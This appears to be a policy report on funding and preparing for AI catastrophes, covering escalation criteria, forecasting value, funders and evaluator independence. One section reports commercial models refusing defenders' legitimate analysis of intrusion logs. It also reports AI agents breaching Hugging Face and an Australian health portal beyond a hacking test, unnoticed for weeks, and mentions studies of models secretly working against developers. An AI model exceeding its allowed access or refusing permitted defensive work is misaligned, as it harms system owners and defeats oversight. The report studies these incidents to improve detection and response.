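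The proposed criteria give inconsistent results for the deepfakes. Gomez and colleagues list them as a case for escalation because the combined harm was severe, but the case scored only level 3 in every category against the scale's numerical descriptions. An official who followed the written scale would not have escalated it on severity. Because the researchers both designed the criteria and judged the results, they recommend testing the criteria next in exercises with outside participants.

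### Watching for emergencies

An emergency watch team can act without waiting for a company's report. Sentinel's forecasters follow events such as North Korean missile tests and large cyberattacks or malfunctions. After raising an alarm, they keep working with Sentinel's emergency response team to forecast what might happen next. They concentrate on the near term, where forecasts based on human judgement are most accurate.

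This arrangement suits crises that begin in public view, but if an AI agent enters a company's network unnoticed, outside forecasters have no new evidence to update their forecasts. *Signals in the Noise* therefore recommends that oversight bodies have access to non-public data about infrastructure, and that investigators examine AI companies' safety disclosures as critically as any other interested party's statements about itself.

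### Two incidents in 2026

AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems in the US and Australia in 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette. Two of the OpenAI cases show how detection and notification worked.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | | An OpenAI system gains access |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break in during a test of their hacking skills | |
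| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical reconstruction | |
| August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | OpenAI learns of the access |
| 10 September | | OpenAI tells the Australian government |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, raised the alarm before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI identified the agents a week after the attack ended, about as long as the fictional investigators needed in Robot Insurgency. It therefore contained them too late to limit the intrusion, though containment could still prevent another one. OpenAI later also paused some training.

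Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done and which passwords and keys it had reached. Its staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to help. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed safeguards that misclassified the evidence as an attempted attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model they ran on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Hugging Face still wants safeguards on commercial models, but recommends that defenders have a tested model of their own in reserve.

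RAND's players had suggested relying on partnerships with AI companies for this kind of rapid analysis. The July incident suggests that the partners need to agree in advance on how defenders will get past the safeguards. It also complicates the case against open-weight models, since defenders can run them in an emergency without anyone's permission. But it is not evidence that releasing models openly would have prevented the break-in.

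The Medicare case went worse, as the Australian government learned of the access to its public health insurance scheme 84 days after it happened. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known if the company had not told them, according to The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*. The government could not contain the incident during those 12 weeks, and a watch team relying on public information could not have warned it. Tabletop exercises usually skip this stage because they begin after officials know that something is wrong.

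Stricter reporting rules would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI learned of the access at some point in August, so between 44 and 74 of the 84 days had passed before it had anything to report. A 72-hour limit like New York's, counted from that discovery, would have brought the news at least a week earlier. But New York's rule was not yet in force, and the American state laws require developers to report to state officials, who may have no duty to tell a foreign government. SB 53 also probably would not have applied, because most of its triggers require physical harm.

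The criteria proposed by Gomez and colleagues would come closer, since a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation, without proof of harm. But escalation can start only after somebody notices the loss of control. To shorten the time before detection, which is the longer part of the delay, AI companies would have to monitor their own agents more closely, and governments would have to get better at spotting intruders in their own systems.

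## The case for funding this work under deep uncertainty

Governments and donors have to fund most of the preparation for an AI catastrophe before they know whether one is coming, and nobody can give them a reliable probability. The money pays for better monitoring, rehearsed plans and staff who can test models. Supporters offer four arguments for funding this work anyway: its expected value, the value of information, its robustness across different futures, and the years it takes to build institutions that few others will fund.

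### Expected value

An expected-value argument needs two estimates: how much a catastrophe would cost, and how far the work would lower its probability. The work pays for itself if the fall in probability multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost. A $100 million programme to prevent a $10 trillion loss breaks even at:

$100 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

That target is modest only if the risk is large to begin with. If the risk is 0.35%, the AI experts' figure for 2030 in the 2022 tournament, the programme has to remove about 1/350 of it. If the risk is 0.01%, the superforecasters' figure, the programme has to remove a tenth of it, which is a lot to expect from $100 million.

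Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this reasoning to the US government. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined, these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out the benefit:

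1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion.

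The package passes the test on cautious assumptions, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost assuming the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, a value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for which they have no data. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. That reduction is about 5% of the total risk they estimate. If the total risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction.

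Of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, only $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and almost all the rest is for biosecurity. For pandemics, they have a second argument that needs no forecast of unprecedented events because it relies on a historical record, which AI catastrophes lack. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the US $16 trillion, happens about once a century. Cutting that 1% yearly chance by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year.

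### Jones's estimate of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a much larger figure for AI alone. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head.

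His model includes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could cut that risk by half, and spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The welfare of future generations is given no weight. With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The inputs to Jones's model are guesses, so he ran it 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). In 33.1% of the runs optimal spending was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

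The 15.8% looks too high on the March 2025 draft's own figures. It comes to about $134,000 per person over ten years to remove a third of a risk, when removing all of it would be worth $100,000. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year of reduced consumption, although people would consume less for all ten. If all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 42 cents of benefit, and the best level of spending is zero unless the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%.

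This correction undermines the case for spending a large share of GDP, but has little bearing on small programmes. Jones guessed that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, but the first few hundred million dollars could do far more per dollar if they went to the most promising projects. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion, so a $100 million programme would break even if it lowered the chance of that outcome by 1 in 33 million. A funder still needs some reason to believe that the programme would lower the chance at all.

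### The value of information

A forecast or test helps prevent a catastrophe only if someone receives the result before making a decision and chooses differently because of it.

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of occurring and would cause damage of 100, and a precaution that costs 20 would prevent all of it. Without a forecast, it is better to skip the precaution, because the expected damage is only 10 (10% of 100).

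With a perfect forecast, the decision-maker takes the precaution only when the danger is real. The average cost is 10% of 20, or 2, and the forecast is worth 8.

Now suppose the forecast catches 80% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. There are three ways to incur a cost:

- A correct alarm has an 8% chance (0.8 × 10%) and leads to a precaution costing 20, which adds 1.6.
- A false alarm has a 9% chance (0.1 × 90%) and also leads to a precaution, which adds 1.8.
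- A missed danger has a 2% chance (0.2 × 10%) and costs 100, which adds 2.

The total is 5.4, so this forecast is worth 4.6, more than half as much as a perfect one. An alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 47%, and silence lowers it to 2.4%. The table shows how the forecast's value changes with the cost of the precaution.

| Cost of the precaution | Average cost without the forecast | Average cost with the forecast | Value of the forecast |
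|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A sensible person takes the precaution even when the forecast gives no alarm if it costs 2, and goes without it even after an alarm if it costs 60. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but it is worth nothing because it changes no decision. It is worth most when the precaution costs 10 and the two choices are evenly balanced.

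The history of AI policy gives some reason to doubt that officials would act on better information. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone brought a dramatic change of policy. They advise against fixed trip wires, because people dispute what a threshold means once a system has crossed it. They suggest that officials instead use indicators to decide what to watch and when to revisit a policy. This advice is sensible, but officials who have not committed to a response in advance can always dismiss the latest result.

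Companies have sometimes acted on test results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A funder can therefore ask anyone proposing a forecast who would act differently if the result were high rather than low, and what they would do in each case.

### Robustness

Robust decision making lets planners compare measures without assigning probabilities. They can, for example, compare each measure's *regret*, which is how much more it costs in a given future than the best measure would have. Each cell in this invented example gives the combined cost of the measure and the remaining damage, with the regret in brackets.

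| Measure | Dangerous AI by 2030 | Dangerous AI around 2050 | No dangerous AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (70) | 30 (18) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Build a testing and crisis team | 50 (20) | 12 (0) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Impose strict emergency rules now | 30 (0) | 40 (28) | 35 (35) | 35 |

Building the team is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it is never a very bad choice. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret would build it.

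Much of the argument for preparing early is that preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too early, an asymmetry RAND researchers examined in April 2026. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If it arrives in 2050 and governments prepared in the 2020s, they will have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

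Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. Money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source developers and weaken defences that use today's AI. Some of the harm can't be measured, because nobody can count the research that people decided not to do. The asymmetry argument can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough, because its supporters can always point to a worse catastrophe.

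Each case is right about different measures. In the table, a team wastes 5 if it turns out not to be needed, while emergency rules waste 35. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction, and favour technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of capabilities, and international forums whatever the timeline. They think strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if dangerous AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to job losses only if it is some way off. For security, they would plan on the shorter plausible timelines, because building testing facilities too early does much less harm than being caught unprepared.

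The method still relies on probabilities, because leaving out a future means judging it too unlikely to matter. If a planner adds a fourth future in which only strict emergency rules can prevent a loss of 1,000, the team's largest regret rises to nearly 1,000, and the method selects the emergency rules however far-fetched that future is.

### Lead time and neglect

A new agency needs staff, security clearances, legal powers and agreements with companies. If these take longer to arrange than the warning allows, the government has to start before the warning, as it does for most of the crisis capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated in their pilot. Sarma and colleagues note that economic measures also need lead time. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, even if a government plans to use them only after jobs disappear.

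Suppose an agency takes five years to become useful, and the warning comes two years before the danger. A government that waits for the warning is unprotected for the first three years of the danger. Suppose also that this gap would add $5 billion to its expected losses if the danger arrives, and that starting now costs $1 billion more than waiting. Starting now is then worth the money if the danger has more than a 20% chance of arriving.

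Very short timelines weaken the argument. If AGI arrives within four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, an agency that takes five years to set up will come too late. If AGI arrives in 2050, the government could safely wait for most of two decades. Long projects are most valuable if the danger comes in between. Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

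The argument from neglect is that other people will not pay for this work. AI companies face what Jones, in his interview with Gilson, calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that its rivals will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it races too. Countries have a similar problem, because a country that lowers a global risk pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the US alone, but a group of countries sharing the cost should buy it.

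Each extra dollar also achieves more in a neglected field if funders choose the best projects first. If every doubling of the field's spending lowers the risk by the same amount, adding $100 million to a field that spends $100 million achieves as much as adding $10 billion to one that spends $10 billion.

Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* makes this argument to donors. It describes governments as under-resourced and vulnerable to capture by technology companies, and calls on philanthropists to fill the gap. Its author had recently seen the gap himself while working on AI policy in the British government, but Founders Pledge also raises money for a fund that supports this work.

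A field can be short of money because people overlook it, because it has few projects worth funding, or because most funders have examined the risk and think it is small. A shortage therefore does not prove that more money would help. Neglect strengthens the case for funding a programme that works, but it is not evidence that the programme works.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

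The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the numbers behind many of these calculations are little more than guesses. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but human extinction by AI has no similar precedent. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for a huge asteroid impact using physics and data on thousands of smaller impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

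A good track record cannot settle whose estimates of rare risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. An examiner would need on the order of 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of showing from their scores that the other is better. Someone who habitually rates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have excellent scores for a whole career.

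Their objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and citing the opinion of a group of forecasters is a poor explanation. The objection applies more strongly to banning open models than to hiring people to test them, though testing also needs some justification because taxpayers pay for it.

One reader commented that the same uncertainty undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to know what would increase it. Another reader raised a stronger objection to expected-value arguments. Climate modellers can compare a policy with a world in which nobody cuts emissions, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. The effect of a safety programme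 on the risk is therefore even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor still see value in forecasting milestones, such as test results or economic effects, which they think is more achievable and more meaningful. They also want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This position is close to the robustness argument, so their criticism applies much more strongly to the calculations of Shulman and Thornley and of Jones than to the case for a testing team.

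### Tiny probabilities and the far future

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to justify any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward for belief is infinite if God exists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 100 million lives on average. The backers of almost any project could claim a reduction that small, and nobody could check whether they were right.

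Shulman and Thornley reject this kind of argument as a basis for government policy because it would require heavy taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care in exchange for very small reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They therefore count only what the public is willing to pay to reduce its own risk of death.

That limits the size of the loss, but the change in probability from any one grant is still tiny. This is less of a problem if the grant belongs to a larger effort. If 1,000 programmes costing $100 million each together lowered a risk from 5% to 4%, each would reduce it by one in 100,000 on average. People can debate whether $100 billion would achieve that, but they have nothing to examine if told only that one isolated project has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of working.

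*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows that the calculations about the far future are also wrong by their own standards. Bostrom's seemingly small reduction in risk means raising humanity's chance of surviving a billion years to at least 10⁻⁸. That would require the risk of extinction to fall to around two in a million per century and stay there. Many who make such calculations put this century's risk at 15–20%, so it would have to fall about 100,000-fold.

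A second mistake is to ignore other dangers. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, preventing one catastrophe gains humanity only a few more centuries on average, because something else will probably kill everyone. People who are very pessimistic about the future therefore have less reason to fund work on any single risk, unless they expect the overall danger to pass.

Thorstad applies both corrections to an influential calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which $250 billion of biosecurity spending lowers the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its original level. They assumed the reduction would last a million years, whereas Thorstad limits it to the present century. The table gives the cost per year of life saved under each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three ways of estimating the risk.

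| Estimate of biological risk | Original cost | Corrected, with 20% total risk per century | Corrected, with 1% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125–$5 | $250–$1,000 | $50 or less |
| Model 2 | $31–$1,600 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
| Model 3 | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay near the maximum the planet can support. Birth rates are falling, and one projection that Thorstad cites puts all future births at no more than 30 billion, compared with Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

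These corrections hardly change Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, because it covers a single decade and four fifths of the benefits it counts go to people already alive. They matter more for funders who rely on far-future benefits to make up for weak evidence that a programme works.

### Opportunity cost for governments and donors

Thorstad compares the costs in the table with about $100 per year of life, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. A measure that is good value for a government can still be poor value for a donor. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide on average (0.1% of 5 billion) for $400 billion, or up to $80,000 a life. An American official who values a life at $7 million or more should consider that very good value. But a donor who could save a life from malaria for about $5,000 would save 16 times as many lives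 by spending the money on bed nets. Even if the package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, bed nets would save about three times as many lives per dollar.

The AI part of the package might be more cost-effective on its own, because it excludes the cost of a national network for monitoring waterways and sewage. Its $10 billion would be as cost-effective as the bed nets if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, though nobody has shown that it would. A donor might also do more good by persuading a government to fund the measures than by buying them directly, because the government would otherwise have spent the money on something less effective than bed nets.

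Researchers have their own reasons to want more spending. Sarma and colleagues list RAND among the organisations that test AI systems and lack the resources to keep up. Sarma and colleagues may be right, but funders should compare their proposal with the alternatives as carefully as any other.

### Unpredictable effects and the danger of speeding up AI

Nobody can predict most of the consequences of an action. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) asks when this should worry people who are trying to do good. In the simple case, there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to be good rather than bad. For example, helping a stranger across the road might change the course of history for better or worse. Greaves argues that people can ignore such effects because they add nothing to the action's expected value.

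In the complex case, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. For example, forecasting research that charts rapid AI progress may persuade a government to prepare, but it may also persuade investors to put more money into AI.

Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target for the chip industry. Gordon Moore said companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up that rate. Forecasts of AGI can likewise attract money and talent, though they can also help governments and safety researchers coordinate.

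Forecasting work that speeds up AI could reverse the result of an expected-value calculation. Suppose a $100 million forecasting programme lowers the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 2 in 100,000, but has a 40% chance of also encouraging AI investment that raises it by 3 in 100,000. On average the programme lowers the risk by 0.8 in 100,000, which is worth $80 million, slightly less than it costs. If the chance of speeding up AI were 70%, the programme would raise the risk on average.

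One response to this uncertainty is to estimate each effect and add up the estimates, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the total should even be positive. Greaves suggests choosing projects that aim at the long term from the start, according to Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025). That doesn't help much here, because AI forecasting already aims at the long term and still has both good and bad effects.

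Friederich draws on the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation. An effect is insensitive if it would still have followed from its cause in somewhat different circumstances. Engineers who have learned to run a power grid by hand can restore power after many kinds of attack, and their training does almost nothing to speed up AI. The benefits of a published forecast depend much more on who reads it and what they do next. Funders who worry about acceleration therefore have a reason to prefer response plans to forecasts, and to let testers give some results to governments without publishing them. But secrecy leaves outsiders less able to check the findings, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report did.

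### Deciding with a rough probability

Several of the arguments need only a rough probability. In the information example, the imperfect forecast is useful to anyone who puts the chance of danger between about 3% and 53%. In the regret example, if the only possibilities are dangerous AI by 2030 and no dangerous AI, the testing team has the lowest average cost for any chance of dangerous AI between about 9% and 60%. People whose estimates of the risk differ fivefold could still agree to pay for the forecast and the team.

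Anyone whose estimate falls outside these ranges should reach a different conclusion. If the danger in the information example has only a 1% chance, an alarm raises that to only about 7%, and the precaution still isn't worth buying. The ranges also depend on the costs. A precaution that fully prevents a danger is worth buying whenever the chance of the danger exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss, so one that costs a thousandth of the loss is worth buying if the chance is above 0.1%.

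Measures with everyday uses can be justified without a forecast of catastrophe. A $100 million programme would pay for itself if it prevented about half a per cent of the cybercrime losses that Americans reported for 2025, and any protection against an AI-enabled attack on the power grid would be an additional benefit. Shulman and Thornley make the same kind of argument about ordinary pandemics, and neither Narayanan and Kapoor's objection nor Thorstad's affects this reasoning.

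Preparation for a loss of control is harder to justify this way, because the ability to contain an escaped model has few other uses, so the case depends largely on cost. Naming the agency in charge and drafting the power to make a cloud provider switch off a customer might cost a few million dollars, which could be worth spending even if the danger is very unlikely. A permanent team able to search for a model across thousands of data centres would cost far more. An official could reasonably fund the team if they share the AI experts' view of the risk, or decline to if they share the superforecasters' lower estimate.

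## Choosing what to fund and judging the results

Funders have to choose between applicants, few of whom can prove that they have made a catastrophe less likely. Funders can at least find out who else funds each applicant, what the applicant's earlier work changed, and whether anyone independent has checked that work.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors supplied more than $200 million across all causes in 2025, according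 to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

| Funder | Latest figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Mostly research and fieldbuilding, with no separate total for forecasting or response plans |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million recommended in 2025; $20–40 million expected in 2026 | The 2025 total includes $9.7 million that depends on matching donations; the 2026 range includes $6–12 million for climate, animal welfare and human enhancement |
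| Founders Pledge | Over $1 million in the first half of 2026 | Five grants on frontier AI, including $200,000 from its members |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in grants close to approval | "AI resilience", which includes research on how AI affects young people |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | All its work, from model tests to research on safeguards |
| US institute (CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI) | $10 million a year | All its work |

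Adding these figures up would be misleading, because some are multi-year commitments and others are annual budgets. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years. Epoch AI lists $22.7 million for October 2026, a third of the total, so this was probably the first instalment. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, so money given on its advice can also appear in someone else's total.

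The OpenAI Foundation's main funding pledge covers much more than AI safety. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* announced at least $1 billion over a year for AI resilience, jobs, community programmes and curing diseases combined. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives a figure of $130 million for AI resilience but does not yet name the recipients.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. Faster decisions matter if dangerous AI is close, but they leave less time to look for weaknesses in a proposal.

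The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method. Each evaluator estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. Suppose an evaluator thinks the first $200,000 given to group A does ten units of good per dollar and anything beyond that does three, while group B's first $500,000 does six. With $400,000 to give, the evaluator would give the first $200,000 to A and the rest to B. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software combines their judgements. The fund's 2025 recommendations from this process included $2 million for the AI Futures Project, $1 million for a RAND centre, $750,000 for Metaculus and $548,000 for METR, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

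### One assessment in detail

In 2023 Founders Pledge recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that then had nine staff. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* begins with the problem that governments lack the expertise to manage extreme risks from AI and biology. Britain's uncertainty about who would deal with an escaped AI model supports that view.

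CLTR's staff research a risk and advise senior officials, hoping that the government will adopt their proposals and other countries will copy them. To argue that other countries would follow Britain, Founders Pledge cites Britain's economy, its permanent seat on the UN Security Council and the AI summit it was about to host. Founders Pledge gives no example of another country copying a CLTR policy, so a cautious donor would count only the effects in Britain.

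As evidence of past influence, Founders Pledge cites CLTR's contributions to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy and the extension of the National Security Risk Assessment's time horizon from two years to five. The extension is the strongest evidence of the three because it is a specific change that altered what officials had to consider. A danger expected in four years would previously have fallen outside the assessment. But "contributed to" could mean that CLTR proposed the change or that it supported a decision officials had already made.

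That difference greatly affects value for money. Suppose a think tank spends $600,000 promoting a policy that has a 60% chance of adoption with its help and a 50% chance without. It has raised the chance by ten percentage points, so each additional adoption costs $6 million on average. A funder who credited it with every adoption would put the cost at $1 million. To estimate the chance without the think tank, an assessor could compare drafts from before and after its advice and ask the officials who wrote them what they would otherwise have done.

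CLTR wanted to grow to 15 people by 2025. Founders Pledge lists what the larger team would do, but not what it would cost or which work would go undone without it, so a donor cannot tell what the next $100,000 would buy. Founders Pledge also lists no doubts about CLTR. One is that Founders Pledge is not only an outside judge, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund names it as the charity that receives the fund's 2025 money on CLTR's behalf.

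Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $100,000 grant to CLTR for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge argues that political support for these institutions has weakened and that rebuilding them would cost far more than defending them. CLTR's record of advising officials is only indirect evidence that it can win over the public. The campaign's effect will also be hard to judge, because the institutions might survive without it. Founders Pledge could make this easier by recording now how likely it thinks the institutions are to keep their budgets with and without the campaign.

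Founders Pledge is more open about possible failure in its case for a $156,770 grant to the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, to study how the US government detects and responds to dangerous AI. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* accepts that the government may not adopt every recommendation at once, but argues that the work could still advance discussion among policymakers. Almost any competent report would meet that standard. Because the project was also to explore a safety review board for AI incidents, a stricter test would be whether any agency had set one up, or drafted plans for one, by an agreed date.

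### Questions for a forecasting group

Forecasters are harder to assess than think tanks because the events that matter most may be decades away. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, since it has not arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

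A funder can ask which of a group's forecasting questions have resolved and who graded the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute graded its own tournament, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. To their credit, both published embarrassing misses, but the AI Futures Project also chose which predictions to count. Hiring an outsider to choose and grade the next set of predictions would cost little compared with the grants these groups receive.

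If the group uses a model, it should publish the code and inputs, and show how much each input affects the result. Publication helps only if somebody checks the work. Sarma and colleagues find that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors or test alternative assumptions. Cotra's biological anchors model received thoughtful criticism, but competing research programmes did not develop around it as they have around models in climate science.

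A funder could commission that check. A second team would rebuild the model from its written description, without seeing the code, and run it with the original inputs. If the rebuilt model gave different dates, the code or the description would be wrong. The team would then run the model with its own inputs to show how much of the forecast came from the first team's judgement. Sarma and colleagues suggest bringing in econometricians, historians of technology and others from outside the field, who are less likely to share the first team's assumptions.

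The group should also be able to name a specific decision that its forecast could change, rather than say only that it "will inform policymakers". For example, it might say that the energy department will bring forward its training in manual operation if the forecast lag between closed and open models falls below four months. The funder can then ask the department whether that is true.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. This is a reason to fund data collection rather than another estimate of the date. They also rate the general shift towards earlier dates as robust, although they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and can make the same mistakes.

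### Independence

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that this became public only on the day of the announcement, and that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known. Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, though none of this shows that it did. A set of problems that OpenAI never saw would have helped, as would a contract requiring Epoch AI to name its funder from the start.

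Outside testers can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR refuses payment from AI companies but needs access to their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes clear that the company's agreements with the American and British institutes are voluntary. OpenAI says that outside testers apply their own methods, but the company also helps set the conditions. In a later statement about outside cyber tests, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on their scope and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Some control is reasonable, since a badly isolated test can itself cause a break-in. But a tester that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

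In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

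Embedded evaluators see more but have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement, so their contract matters as much as their access. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed heavy redactions but left METR free to publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was redacted. A funder could treat these terms as the minimum and also ask that a government institute receive the unredacted version.

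Philanthropic funding does not always make evaluators independent of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation plans to support independent testing, but it also controls OpenAI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). An evaluator it paid to test OpenAI's models would be judging a company that its funder controls. The AI Safety Fund pools over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Pooling weakens any one company's influence, but the four companies may still share an interest in avoiding some findings.

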